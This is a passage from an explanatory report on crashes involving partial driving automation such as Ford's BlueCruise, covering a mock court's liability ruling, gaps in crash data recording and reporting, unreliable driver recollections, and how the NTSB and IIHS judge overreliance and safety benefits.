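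The fictional driver sued the manufacturer and the dealer for $268,000. One expert witness testified that people struggle to stay alert while monitoring and miss more after half an hour. The witness also said the unexpected acceleration may have startled the driver into steering too sharply. The manufacturer replied that the car had done what cruise control is supposed to do and that the driver had panicked.

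The mock court found no defect in the design. It accepted that alertness naturally declines when people use such a system, but held that this did not reduce the driver's duty to watch the road. It found the manufacturer's warnings and the dealer's explanation inadequate because handing over a manual and collecting a signature was not enough. It assigned 60% of the responsibility to the driver and 40% to the manufacturer and dealer, which together had to pay $107,000.

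This outcome sets no precedent. It depends on facts that the committee wrote into the story, including the poor explanation, and on the assumption that a better explanation might have helped. At AstaZero, some drivers who had attended a class about the system's limits still crashed.

The mock court's reasoning on design may also soon be outdated. It treated driver monitoring as a future measure still under discussion, but the EU has since required distraction warning systems in new models from 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. A court applying those rules might find it harder to excuse a design that does nothing when a driver's attention fades.

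### What investigators cannot recover

Even a detailed investigation can lack important data. The San Antonio car had a module that should have stored what the sensors detected, but it recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB knows that the car did not brake, but not whether the sensors detected the Honda or whether a collision alert sounded. In the Philadelphia crash, the same type of module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. US rules do not require cars to record how their partial automation behaved.

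Manufacturers may not hear of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Only two of these reports listed data sent by the car as a source, and in one of those the driver had also told Ford. Counts based on such reports are therefore probably too low, and a manufacturer with better data collection can appear to have more crashes.

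Successful corrections are even harder to find. These Fords store the driver's gaze data only after an airbag-type event, hard braking by the driver, or automatic emergency braking. A driver who notices a stopped car early and slows down gently leaves no such record, even if the system missed the car. Investigators see the cases in which both the driver and the system failed, so they cannot tell from these cases how often drivers make up for the system's omissions.

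Needless braking is also difficult to investigate because, if nobody is hurt, a regulator may learn of it only from an owner's complaint, and the owner may not know what the car reacted to. To the driver, braking for a vehicle they had overlooked can feel the same as braking for a bridge. Without sensor data, investigators cannot tell from a complaint which it was. The number of complaints also depends on publicity and on how many people know where to complain, so it is a reason to investigate but a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly.

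The least certain part of these cases is what the drivers were thinking. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention and did not recall any alerts, but the data include two requests in the last half minute. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 103 km/h, well below the recorded speed. Both drivers may have been honest, since people remember sudden events poorly, but their accounts are not reliable evidence of what they knew.

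The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise and its limits. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and had spoken knowledgeably about the system to Ford, but through his lawyer he declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. He may well have known that he had to supervise the car, but he is much less likely to have known that its cruise control would ignore a stopped vehicle at his speed, since the manual did not say so.

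The NTSB also infers overreliance partly from drivers' failure to respond to an obvious hazard. But a driver who is waiting for the car to brake behaves like one who is daydreaming, and a drunk driver might have missed the hazard in any car. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver, and most of those crashes were probably unrelated to automation.

Researchers have to compare similar cars with and without partial automation to find out whether it makes crashes more or less common. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of older Nissan and BMW models, in which cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems such as collision warning and emergency braking.
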